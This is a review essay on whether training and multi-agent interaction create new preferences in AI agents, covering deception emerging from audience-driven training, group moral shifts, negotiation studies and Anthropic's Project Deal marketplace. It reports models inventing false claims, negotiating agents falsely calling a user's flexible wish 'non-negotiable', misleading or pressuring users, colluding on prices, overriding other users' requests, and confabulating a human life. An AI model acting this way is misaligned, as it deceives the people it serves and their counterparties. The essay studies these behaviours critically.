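In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players themselves choose between symbolic moves, after committing to real actions and payments for each combination. In one example, a form of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, each loses 9. In the symbolic version, two dares lead to a lottery that has a 5 in 12 chance of that crash and costs each player 2 on average. The other combinations also change, so that every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The players keep the same preferences,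 and because this only rescales the payoffs, their incentives also stay the same, as in Nash's theory. No original payoff is above 5, so nobody can end up worse off.

### What training reinforces

Training can give an agent a preference that nobody chose. It makes the behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely, which can include parts that did not contribute to the reward. Suppose an agent is learning to sell bicycles, and its friendliest sales pitches are also its most exaggerated. If friendliness wins customers, rewarding sales will also reinforce the exaggeration. The agent may then keep exaggerating, even to customers who dislike exaggeration.

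A trained habit can therefore have several explanations. The reward function may reward it directly, as it would if the agent earned points for friendliness. The habit may be a strategy, whose value comes from the reward it leads to. Or it may be a by-product, like the exaggeration. A by-product is the best candidate for a new preference, because neither the reward function nor the habit's usefulness explains it.

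In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide items whose values were private. Some agents were rewarded only for their own share, and others for the pair's combined total. Agents could send each other messages that had no fixed meaning, but only the second group learned to use them well. Those agents' concern for their partners was part of the reward function from the start, and the messages were a strategy for acting on it.

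Pricing algorithms are a clear case of agents learning a new strategy without acquiring new preferences. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program's reward was its own profit. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then gradually recovered. The programs' pursuit of profit explains both the high prices and the retaliation.

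Selection can also act on the reward function itself. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used games in which a group does well if its members look after a shared resource, though each member would rather leave that to others. Each agent learned from its own points plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from the rewards of everyone in the group. These networks evolved. Cooperation emerged when a network's survival depended on the whole group's score, but not when agents were matched at random and survival depended on the score of the network's owner. This is close to indirect evolution, since the agents learned from one set of rewards while another determined which networks survived. Evolution created a concern for others that was not in the original points, but selection on the group's score favoured that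 concern directly, and the agents did not bargain.

### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

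El and Zou used another model to check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for the second method.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
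| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, and the reward depended only on the audience's choice, so the training did not directly reward deception. El and Zou regard the deception as a by-product of competition. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

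The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than this account suggests. Llama's social media posts became more popular while false claims in them became rarer. With the simpler training method, Qwen won only 50.08 per cent of its sales contests, hardly better than chance, yet its rate of misleading claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Something other than success with the audience, such as the fine-tuning itself, may have caused that rise. A model trained on randomly chosen versions would be a useful comparison.

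It is also unclear what the models learned to prefer. Perhaps they learned that concrete details win, and made up a detail when the description lacked one. Inventing silicone would then be a strategy, and a fairly successful one, since human participants preferred a trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou could test this by training the models extensively with an audience that checks every claim and rejects false ones, then seeing whether they still invent materials.

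### Training on negotiation itself

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B by having two copies of it negotiate over dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Their instructions gave the copies opposing outlooks, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. Another language model judged whether the copies had reached an agreement within seven rounds. If they had, it scored their final answer from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failure to agree scored 0.

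The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training compared the eight scores:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose seven negotiations score 4 and one fails, scoring 0. The average is 3.5, so each success is 0.5 above it and the failure is 3.5 below. Training then pushes the model away from what it said in the failed negotiation seven times as strongly as it pushes the model towards what it said in any one of the successful ones.

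During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. When the models answered with some randomness, the trained model beat the original in 63 per cent of comparisons on conflict resolution. It also won 63 per cent of comparisons on Collective Agency in answers to open-ended questions that did not call for negotiation. When both models gave their most likely answers, it won only 52 per cent of the comparisons on the open-ended questions. So at least some of what the model learned carried over to situations without bargaining, as one would expect if its preferences had really changed.

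However, the training directly rewarded high Collective Agency scores, and the change may not have come from negotiating at all. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separately test the effects of the dilemmas, the opposing outlooks, the dialogue and the training method. A model trained only on open-ended questions, without negotiation, scored higher on Collective Agency for such questions than the negotiating model did, but it was worse at resolving conflicts.

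The agreement rate could still reflect an unintended preference, because the trained model might have learned to value agreement for its own sake. The instructions told each agent to stay true to its outlook, but the reward function penalised every failure to agree and did not measure how well the deal served that outlook. Anantaprayoon and colleagues note that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. One could test this by offering the trained model a deal that is plainly worse for its assigned outlook than no deal, in a setting where agreement earns no reward. The original model would need to face the same offer for comparison, since it already reached agreement 91 per cent of the time.

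Changes made by training last beyond a single conversation, and other research suggests when they are likely to be large. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at intervals during training, and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in answers came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When Llama-3-3B was trained on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training.

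Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed the models' views very little, because the two answers tended to express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs whose answers expressed different values, the models' views changed. Likewise, training on successful negotiations should change a model's values mainly when the higher-scoring and lower-scoring dialogues express different values. Researchers could test this by asking a model about its values before and after it learns to bargain, and asking the same questions of a second copy trained on the same dialogues with the scores shuffled.

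## Controlled experiments with groups of language-model agents

In most experiments with groups of language-model agents, researchers don't retrain the models, so agents running on the same model differ only in the text they have read, such as their instructions, their partners' messages and a record of earlier rounds. Researchers can test the same model with and without a history of dealing with others, and write any history they like into its prompt. This makes it easier to look for preferences that interaction creates, but also raises the question of whether a model that never changes can acquire a preference at all.

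### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a very simple negotiation game. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if their letters match, whichever letter it is, and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points, but does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger group. The program shuffles the list every time, so a letter's position cannot explain its popularity.

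The team used four models, all from 2024 or earlier. With each model, the population settled on a single letter, as expected, since agreement was rewarded. The ten letters were equally good, so each should have won about one run in ten, but some won far more often than others, and the favourites differed from model to model.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that interaction can produce a collective bias even when each agent, tested alone, has none. When the whole alphabet was available, agents already preferred A. They overwhelmingly chose it first, and the populations settled on it. But when agents running on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from ten letters that excluded A, their first choices showed no significant preference, and their populations still came to favour particular letters.

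To find out how, the researchers cut the list to two names, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from a coin toss. In the second round, an agent nearly always kept a name that had just matched and switched from one that had not. These reactions balanced out, leaving M's share at 48.7 per cent.

The balance broke down in the third round. Each row of the table below compares two memories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the names alike would have the same figure in both columns.

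| The agent's first two rounds | Chooses M, if its last partner chose M | Chooses Q, if its last partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| No match, then no match | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then no match | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| No match, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that has failed to match twice usually copies its last partner if that partner chose M, but does so less than half the time if the partner chose Q. The eight memories are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives M a share of 56.3 per cent. Nearly four-fifths of M's lead comes from agents that have failed twice. This lead then grows because agents that choose the more common name match more often and so keep choosing it.

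The experimenters also started some populations with all agents already agreed on one name. When Llama 3.1 agents began with Q, they drifted to M without outside pressure, although the first agents to switch lost points. The table suggests how this can happen. An agent that has matched twice on Q still tries M about 1.1 per cent of the time, and its partner will then usually switch to M. Slips from M to Q are about a tenth as common. The agents in these populations remembered five rounds instead of two, so the exact rates would differ, but a small imbalance of this kind can move a whole population from Q to M and keep it there.

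### Was the bias created or already there?

Ashery and colleagues attribute the bias to the different memories that agents build up by interacting with each other. However, the figures in the table seem to come from single agents that the experimenters supplied with prepared memories. If so, writing two failed rounds into a prompt is enough to produce the bias towards M, without any interaction between agents.

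One of the team's own checks supports this. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and measured the probability it gave to each name. The names were random strings of characters that started with almost equal probabilities. A strong bias appeared as soon as the prompt contained one remembered round. Therefore, neither instruction tuning nor a preference for particular letters can be the whole cause.

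This evidence suggests that the bias was already present in how the model responds to memories, and that the population supplied the memories that triggered it. A test with an empty memory was too narrow to reveal it. The case resembles that of the agent that had learned to seek old bicycles when everyone thought it was seeking cheap ones.

This argument could settle the question by definition, much as letting utility depend on whole histories does. The model's weights never change, so its response to any text is in some sense already in them. If that makes a preference latent, then no conversation could create one.

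A more useful test is whether the choices of single agents can predict the group's favourite. In the two-name game, each remembered round has four possible forms, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five rounds. A researcher could show each memory to a single agent, record its choices, and use the resulting list to simulate the population. The list should predict the favourite, since the prompt contains almost nothing else about the past, so by this standard the bias is latent. A bias that the list failed to predict, perhaps because it depended on how two agents had talked to each other, would more plausibly be new.

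The population's favourite name is still a real group preference, because the agents' joint choices reliably rank M above Q and no agent with an empty memory does so. A new want is harder to find in any individual agent. Once M has spread, choosing it is the best way to earn points, so M is valuable as a means to points. An agent whose memory is wiped goes back to choosing M about half the time. The only sign of anything more is that an agent given mirrored memories, which contain the same evidence about both names, still leans towards M.

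Ashery and colleagues' practical warning holds however one classifies the bias. Safety evaluators who questioned the agents one at a time, with no interaction history, would have judged them neutral.

### Groups that discuss moral dilemmas

Unlike the agents in the naming game, those in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) could give each other reasons. Earlier studies had found that people in groups are more willing than individuals to accept harm for the greater good, and this study tested whether language models behave similarly.

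The study tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. In the solo condition, an agent read a dilemma, wrote an argument, and rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds with instructions to work towards a consensus. Each copy then privately wrote an argument and rated the act, after reading that the others would not see its answers.

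In personal dilemmas, someone has to inflict direct harm, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. Groups rated such acts as more acceptable than solo agents did, with the odds of a rating above any given point about 1.8 times as high (a difference of 0.594 on the logit scale). If 30 per cent of solo ratings were above 3, for instance, about 44 per cent of group ratings would be. All six models moved in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person to save several.

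A sample discussion shows how far ratings can move. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, or on both if the parent refuses to choose. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2. The second replied with a 3, the first moved to 4, and the second to 5. By the last round both had reached 6, and their private ratings were 7 and 6. They had learned nothing new about the dilemma, but one had introduced the idea of "moral resilience", which both then praised repeatedly.

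This comes closer to a preference change than anything in the naming game. The agents judged the same act with the same consequences, and they gave their final ratings in private, so they were probably not just conceding to a partner. But the whole discussion was still in the prompt when they gave those ratings, and an agent that has just argued for a 6 may stick to it to be consistent. A fresh copy of the model without the transcript would rate the dilemma as the solo agents did. The agent itself has therefore changed only if the transcript counts as part of it.

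It is also unclear whether the agents needed a partner to shift. The solo agents wrote one argument and gave one rating, while the groups had six rounds in which to reconsider. The group condition also added more text, an instruction to seek consensus and another agent's arguments, any of which could have caused the shift. Extra reasoning alone is not a very convincing explanation, because QwQ and Qwen3 reason at length before answering even when alone, and both still shifted in groups. Rereading their own stated opinions could still have had an effect, though, since that is different from thinking longer before stating one. Fairer comparisons would be a lone agent that revised its own argument six times and an agent that only read a finished discussion between two others.

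The results also do not suggest that the groups acquired a consistent utilitarian outlook. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to inflict harm. They report that groups became more impartial overall, but their estimates for individual models show that impartiality fell in five of the six and acceptance of harm rose in five. In another set of dilemmas, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 agents became less accepting of harmful omissions, and groups of Qwen2.5 agents became less accepting of harmful actions.

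Politeness towards the partner may have made the agents more lenient towards the act, though the experiment was not designed to test this. An automated classifier labelled 33 per cent of group arguments as mainly expressing approval, compared with 12 per cent of solo arguments. In the sample discussion, nearly every message opens with appreciation for the previous one.

### Values that were wrong from the start

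Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether agents' values keep shifting over many discussions, using about 1,200 simulated people. They took each person's background from a real respondent to the World Values Survey. They also gave each person a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

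Each persona had about six conversations with personas from other cultures, on topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. After each one, a summary that included an estimate of how the discussion had affected the persona's values was added to its memory, so those values could change from one conversation to the next.

The personas' values seldom drifted. By the stricter of two measures, drift occurred in 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o personas, 3.9 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash personas and 6.4 per cent of personas run on the small model Gemma 4 E4B. But in their first two conversations, only 44.2 per cent of GPT-4o personas, 44.6 per cent of Gemini personas and 32.1 per cent of Gemma personas had clearly expressed the values in their instructions. Most of the mismatch between assigned and final values was therefore there almost from the beginning, and comparing only those two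 would make it look as if discussion had converted a large share of the personas.

Personas with moderate values were the least likely to keep them. The researchers gave 19.8 per cent of personas a middle position on both scales, but only 13 per cent of GPT-4o personas and 6.6 per cent of Gemma personas held one at the end. The biographies were part of the problem. When the researchers removed the demographic details for a subset of 82 personas, the share of faithful GPT-4o personas rose to 71 per cent. A model's assumptions about, say, an elderly farmer may conflict with the values it is supposed to express.

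The low drift rates may understate how much the personas' values changed, because Atif and colleagues used the first two conversations, which averaged nearly ten turns each, as the baseline. A shift during those conversations would count as a failure to adopt the assigned values, not as drift. Agents can shift that quickly. In the discussion about the two children, the ratings went from 2 to 5 in the first four messages.

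The team found that personas instructed to be persuasive were much more likely to depart from their assigned values. The researchers suspect that such instructions push a model into a generic style of arguing, but the personas may also have changed position during their first debates. A questionnaire before the first conversation would distinguish between these explanations.

The study therefore doesn't contradict Keshmirian and colleagues' results. Their agents were told to reach a consensus, while these personas had to consider whether they wanted the other person to move towards their values. An agent may also shift early in a conversation and then stay where it is.

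### Separating the agent from the network

A group's expressed values may shift because its members are easily swayed or because the group is organised in a way that spreads influence. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measures the two separately.

To measure how easily one agent is swayed, they have it answer yes-or-no questions about a value, such as preserving one's public image, after it has read the answers of five other agents. Some of these have prompts that make them take an extreme position. Another language model scores every agent's support for the value from 0 to 10. The researchers vary the others' positions and fit a line:

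*y* = *βx* + *c*

Here *x* is the average score of the answers the agent has read, *y* is the agent's own score, *c* is a constant, and the slope *β* is the agent's susceptibility. If *β* is 0.5 and the others' average rises from 4 to 8, the agent's own score rises by 2. Averaged over 56 values, *β* ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.61 for Gemma 3. *β* also varied greatly between values and was low for friendship and self-discipline.

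For the group as a whole, they disturb one agent and see what reaches the agents that give the final answer:

system susceptibility = change in the final score / change at the disturbed agent

Suppose every agent has a *β* of 0.5, and a disturbance raises one agent's score by 8. If the final agent reads only that agent's answer, its own score rises by 4, and the system susceptibility is 0.5. If it also reads three undisturbed agents, the average score it reads rises by only 2 and its own score by 1, so the system susceptibility is 0.125. The second group is four times as resistant, although its members respond to what they read in the same way.

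The results broadly fit this logic. Disturbances to high-*β* values persisted through several layers of agents, while disturbances to low-*β* values soon faded. A disturbance did more damage when it started with a central agent, and less when the disturbed agent was also reading the output of many undisturbed agents.

If two groups of identical agents end up with different values, the only reason may be how the agents are connected. Changing the voting rule for the three workers similarly changed the group's result, but here the agents influence each other's answers before the group decides. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from repeated group discussions, in which the majority gradually prevailed even over a moderator that had initially opposed it.

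Liu and colleagues say that they measure the values agents express, which need not match anything more lasting in the model. An agent that reads five answers in favour of something and then agrees may only be going along. One of their results hints that agents treat the other answers as evidence. With the average position held roughly constant, agents moved further when the answers they read were varied than when they were nearly identical. Giving more weight to five independent opinions than to one opinion repeated five times is sensible, but it is not obvious what other agents' opinions could tell an agent about its own values.

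### First prices and first offers

Unlike the agents above, those in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* have to divide something with an opponent. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model and warranty. The experimenters drew each agent's utility weights at random and kept them fixed during the negotiation. If those weights determined the deal, the price should tend to be higher when the seller cares more about price and lower when the buyer does. In 123 negotiations that ended with a sedan, the final price was only weakly related to either side's weight on price, but strongly related to the first price proposed.

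The final price shows which deal two agents accepted, but not how either of them ranks the alternatives. It therefore doesn't establish that the opening price changed what the agents wanted, in the way that a landlord's repeated offers may have changed what Gimpel's students felt entitled to. According to the researchers, the agents start from the first number they see and adjust it a little, without looking for trades that their weights would favour. An agent can do this while its preferences stay the same.

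The link with the opening price may also not be entirely causal. The agents chose their own opening prices, so whatever made a buyer open low could also have made it hold out for a low price later. Price accounted for only 17 per cent of the buyer's utility, which makes the weak link with the price weights less surprising. To test for a new preference, an experimenter could assign opening prices at random and afterwards ask each agent to choose between contracts without bargaining. If agents that had heard a high opening price then chose more expensive cars than their weights implied, the opening price would have affected their later choices as well as the deal.

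In the same experiments, giving the seller a summary of the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is no deal and 1 is the best possible contract, the buyer's average utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. Sellers tended to give buyers what they believed the buyers wanted and to get little in return. They were just as accommodating when neither side had such a summary, so this tendency was probably there before the talks began, rather than being sympathy that grew during them.

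*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives further evidence that models have such tendencies before they negotiate. In its experiments, nine models received the same payoff formulas, and each bargained with a copy of itself. On average, buyers received 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The main car experiments also used a Qwen model, and buyers did better than sellers there too. A researcher who didn't know about these differences could easily conclude that negotiation had created a tendency the model already had.

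The order in which offers arrive can matter as well as their size. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for services and businesses' agents send them proposals. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality.

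If a customer's agent chose the business that replied first but would have chosen another had that one replied sooner, its choice reflects the order of the proposals and not a ranking of the businesses. The choice therefore does not mean that the agent came to like the business. The agent may prefer to finish the task quickly, but it would have had that preference before any proposal arrived. An agent would show a new preference if it accepted a restaurant's offer that arrived first, then later chose the same restaurant when its offer came last and was no better than the others.

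Huang and colleagues found that agents acting as sellers in these markets could drift into keeping prices high without being told to, and that warnings against it often failed to stop them. The pursuit of profit explains this behaviour without any new preference for high prices, as it does for Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

### Flexible wishes presented as fixed demands

Agents that bargain for someone else provide the most direct cases in which new preferences seem to form. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In some runs, an agent had its user's preferences in its prompt and bargained alone. In others, another language model played the user, who held the preferences, answered the agent's questions and had to approve the deal. The preferences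 were the same in both conditions.

Agents with a user present earned 13.7 per cent more on average. In 17.35 per cent of runs, they also told the other side that one of the user's flexible wishes was a fixed requirement, compared with 2.92 per cent when no user was present. One user had explained that a certain target was worth pushing for but that a deal could fall short of it, and had warned the agent against making up a tougher limit. The agent still told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable".

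Anyone who saw only the messages between the two agents would be wrong about what the user wanted. But refusing to concede is a familiar bargaining tactic, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in 1956, and a negotiator who claims to have no room to move may be ready to accept less. To find out what the agent would accept, the other side would have to reject its demand and offer less. If the agent then refused deals that its user would have approved, its behaviour would be directed at a stricter goal than the user's. Even then, the agent might have misunderstood the user, although that is hard to believe when the user had been so explicit.

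Hardening a demand correlated only weakly with the agent's payout (0.08), which makes it less likely that agents do it as a tactic to increase that payout. A model trained on a great deal of human haggling may simply imitate the way hard bargainers talk.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that, for at least some kinds of bad behaviour, the setting matters more than what the user asks for. They replaced the user with one that answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in payout disappeared, but agents still misled their users or put unjustified pressure on them in 8.6 per cent of runs, compared with 14.3 per cent when the user took an active part. This user expressed no wishes, so the agents cannot have picked up the behaviour from its instructions.

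Agents also made more aggressive opening offers in several of the games when they had a user. The program chose at random which agent would go first, so about half of these offers came before the other side had said anything. If a study measured an agent's preferences without a user, and then again after it had bargained for one, the effect of having a user could therefore be mistaken for an effect of bargaining. To avoid this, the user would have to be present for both measurements.

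## Agents trading for real people

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a language model played the user, so the user's preferences were exactly those the researchers had written in the prompt. Real people know things about their tastes that they never mention, and sometimes don't know what they want until they see it. An agent that trades for them has to rely on its own estimate of their preferences, which may be wrong before any bargaining starts.

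### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company ran in December 2025, in which agents based on its language model, Claude, traded for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's agent received these answers as instructions and had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack, without a set format for offers and without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

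Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and the employees learned which one after they filled in a survey.

Parallel runs help explain surprising purchases because the wishes a person stated in the interview stay the same while the negotiations differ. With a single run, such a purchase could come from the person, the agent or the other traders. If someone's agent buys the same strange object in every run, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the instructions. If it buys something different each time, the course of the trading probably matters more.

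An employee called Rowan wanted to buy a colleague's broken folding bicycle. Rowan's agent paid $38 when the seller's agent ran on Haiku and $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus. Both prices were within the $100 limit that Rowan's agent had announced, so the price could rise by about 70 per cent without either person wanting anything new.

The bicycle is an extreme case. Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items in different runs, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. When Anthropic compared repeat sales across all four runs, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are still large for a market where the median price was $12, though Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

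People's bargaining instructions to their agents seem to have mattered less. Some asked for a friendly approach and others for low opening offers. Items from sellers who wanted aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the effect of the tactics was not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted aggressive tactics did not pay significantly less either.

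The agents could follow instructions. Rowan had asked for one that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and it stayed in character while haggling over the folding bicycle. The experiment had so few people that it may have missed a moderate effect. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) cites a study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's personality traits did affect how their agents negotiated, through the instructions those people wrote.

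The Project Deal survey showed people their results from all four runs, without revealing which models had produced them. People with weaker agents could see what other deals they might have got, contrary to Baronchelli's remark in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), though they could not have done so in an ordinary market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. People's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargained for them.

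### Nineteen ping-pong balls

An employee named Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. Another agent was selling 19 ping-pong balls, which its listing described as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". Mikaela's agent offered $3, repeated the phrase, and wrote that the balls sounded like "exactly the kind of delightfully weird thing I'd want". This happened in the run whose trades were carried out, so Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

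The agent's liking for ping-pong balls looks more like a new preference than anything else in Project Deal, since nobody had told the agent to want them. But bargaining can't have created the liking, because the agent stated it in its first message to the seller, before they had haggled over anything. At most, it came from reading the listing.

The simplest explanation is that Mikaela's instruction left the choice to the agent, so anything it bought would have looked like a whim. The agent needed something for under $5, and there may not have been many such things for sale. If this is right, it bought the balls only to carry out the instruction.

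The model may also have already had a taste for odd objects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that people can't specify in advance their preferences for every decision they delegate, so a model fills gaps in its instructions with its own attitudes, such as its attitude to risk. The paper also argues that a model that can reason may still choose incoherently. If its choices form a cycle, as the flatmates' votes did, it may have no stable taste.

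The buyer's agent also repeated the seller's wording almost exactly. Every agent in that run used Opus 4.5, so one copy of the model wrote the description and another responded to it. Baronchelli describes a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products and tended to favour those that a language model had described, more than human evaluators did.

Finally, the agent may have been playing a part. A model allowed to buy itself a present might write what a whimsical AI character would say about one. When Rowan's agent got the folding bicycle, it called itself "the happiest drifter west of the Mississippi", but few people would take this as evidence that it had wanted to ride it.

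One purchase fits all four explanations. Repeated runs with small changes could separate them:

| Explanation | Change to the market | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction | Describe every cheap item plainly and shuffle the list | The agent's choices vary widely |
| Existing taste | Make the same change | The balls, or similar oddities, keep winning |
| Seller's wording | Move the "orbs of possibility" line to a stapler | The agent starts buying the stapler |
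| Role-play | Tell the agent to act as a thrifty accountant buying itself a gift | The agent's choice changes with the character |

About 50 runs of each version would be enough to distinguish an item the agent picks 10 per cent of the time from one it picks 40 per cent of the time. Comparing the gifts from the four existing runs would be a start. If the agent chose at random among 20 affordable items, it would buy the same one in all four runs only once in 8,000 times. Anthropic's account describes only the gift from the run that counted.

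Some of these explanations overlap. If Claude plays a whimsical character whenever it chooses for itself, and that character reliably picks strange objects, then Claude prefers strange objects in the measurable sense of "prefer". But it would have had that preference before the market opened.

A researcher could test whether the negotiation created a preference by letting the agent swap the balls for something it had ranked higher beforehand, and offering the same swap to a copy that had read the listing and received the balls without negotiating. If the agent usually kept the balls and the copy usually swapped them, the negotiation would have affected the choice, at least within that conversation.

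### A new home and a chair

Another agent in Project Deal invented a personal life. While arranging for an employee called Alé to spend a free day with a colleague's dog, it excused a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place, where it now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person chatting online. In Anthropic's earlier *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent running a small office shop claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

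A stranger reading the message might think the agent had developed an interest in furniture. Other explanations are much the same as for the ping-pong balls. The agent's instructions may not have covered how to excuse a delay, or the model may habitually fill such gaps with small talk. The chair may have come from another message in the market, or the agent may have been imitating a person. Researchers could test these explanations by replaying the conversation many times from just before the excuse. In some replays they would tell the agent to write openly as an AI, in others they would remove any mention of chairs from what it had read, and in others they would make the other agent's messages less chatty.

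These replays would reveal a preference only if the invented detail affected what the agent did next. For example, the agent might turn down a chair that Alé had asked for because it had written that it already owned a remarkable one. Offering it one would be an easy test. If it refused, it would be acting on a story it had made up instead of its user's wishes, at least while the story stayed in its prompt.

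Agents can also make things up about other people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent, and the agents had to share something such as a budget or a group food order. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people or overrode other users' requests, although this varied considerably with the model and the task. Someone who saw only the final food order might think the users had a taste that none of them had expressed.

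### What an agent knows about its person

One employee's agent in Project Deal bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his preferences so accurately, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second snowboard himself. The agent chose a kind he liked but didn't account for the one he had, and how much a person wants something usually depends on what they already have. Missing information is enough to explain the purchase, whatever happened in the negotiation.

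*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) treats this as a general problem in which an agent may act against a person's wishes because the person could not fully put them into words, even if the agent has no preferences of its own. In the paper's experiment, each participant chooses between lotteries and then writes a prompt telling an AI agent what they prefer. The participant and two agents running on Opus 4.5, one guided by the prompt and the other by the participant's past choices, then choose between new lotteries. The experiment involves no negotiation, so bargaining cannot explain any mismatch between the agents' choices and the participant's.

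Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, measured this kind of gap in a market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books by interest, so that Anthropic could compare the ranking with their agent's.

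The two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short chat. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an average agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect agreement, that is 0.22. Even a perfect agent might not reach 1, because people asked to rank ten unread books twice would probably not give the same order both times. Still, an agent that gets about 18 pairs wrong will sometimes trade away a book its person would have enjoyed for one they would not.

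According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. An agent that is mistaken about how a person ranks the books can bargain skilfully for one that the person wants less. Someone who saw the person's ranking and the final swap, but not the agent's initial ranking, might conclude that the agent had acquired a new preference while trading.

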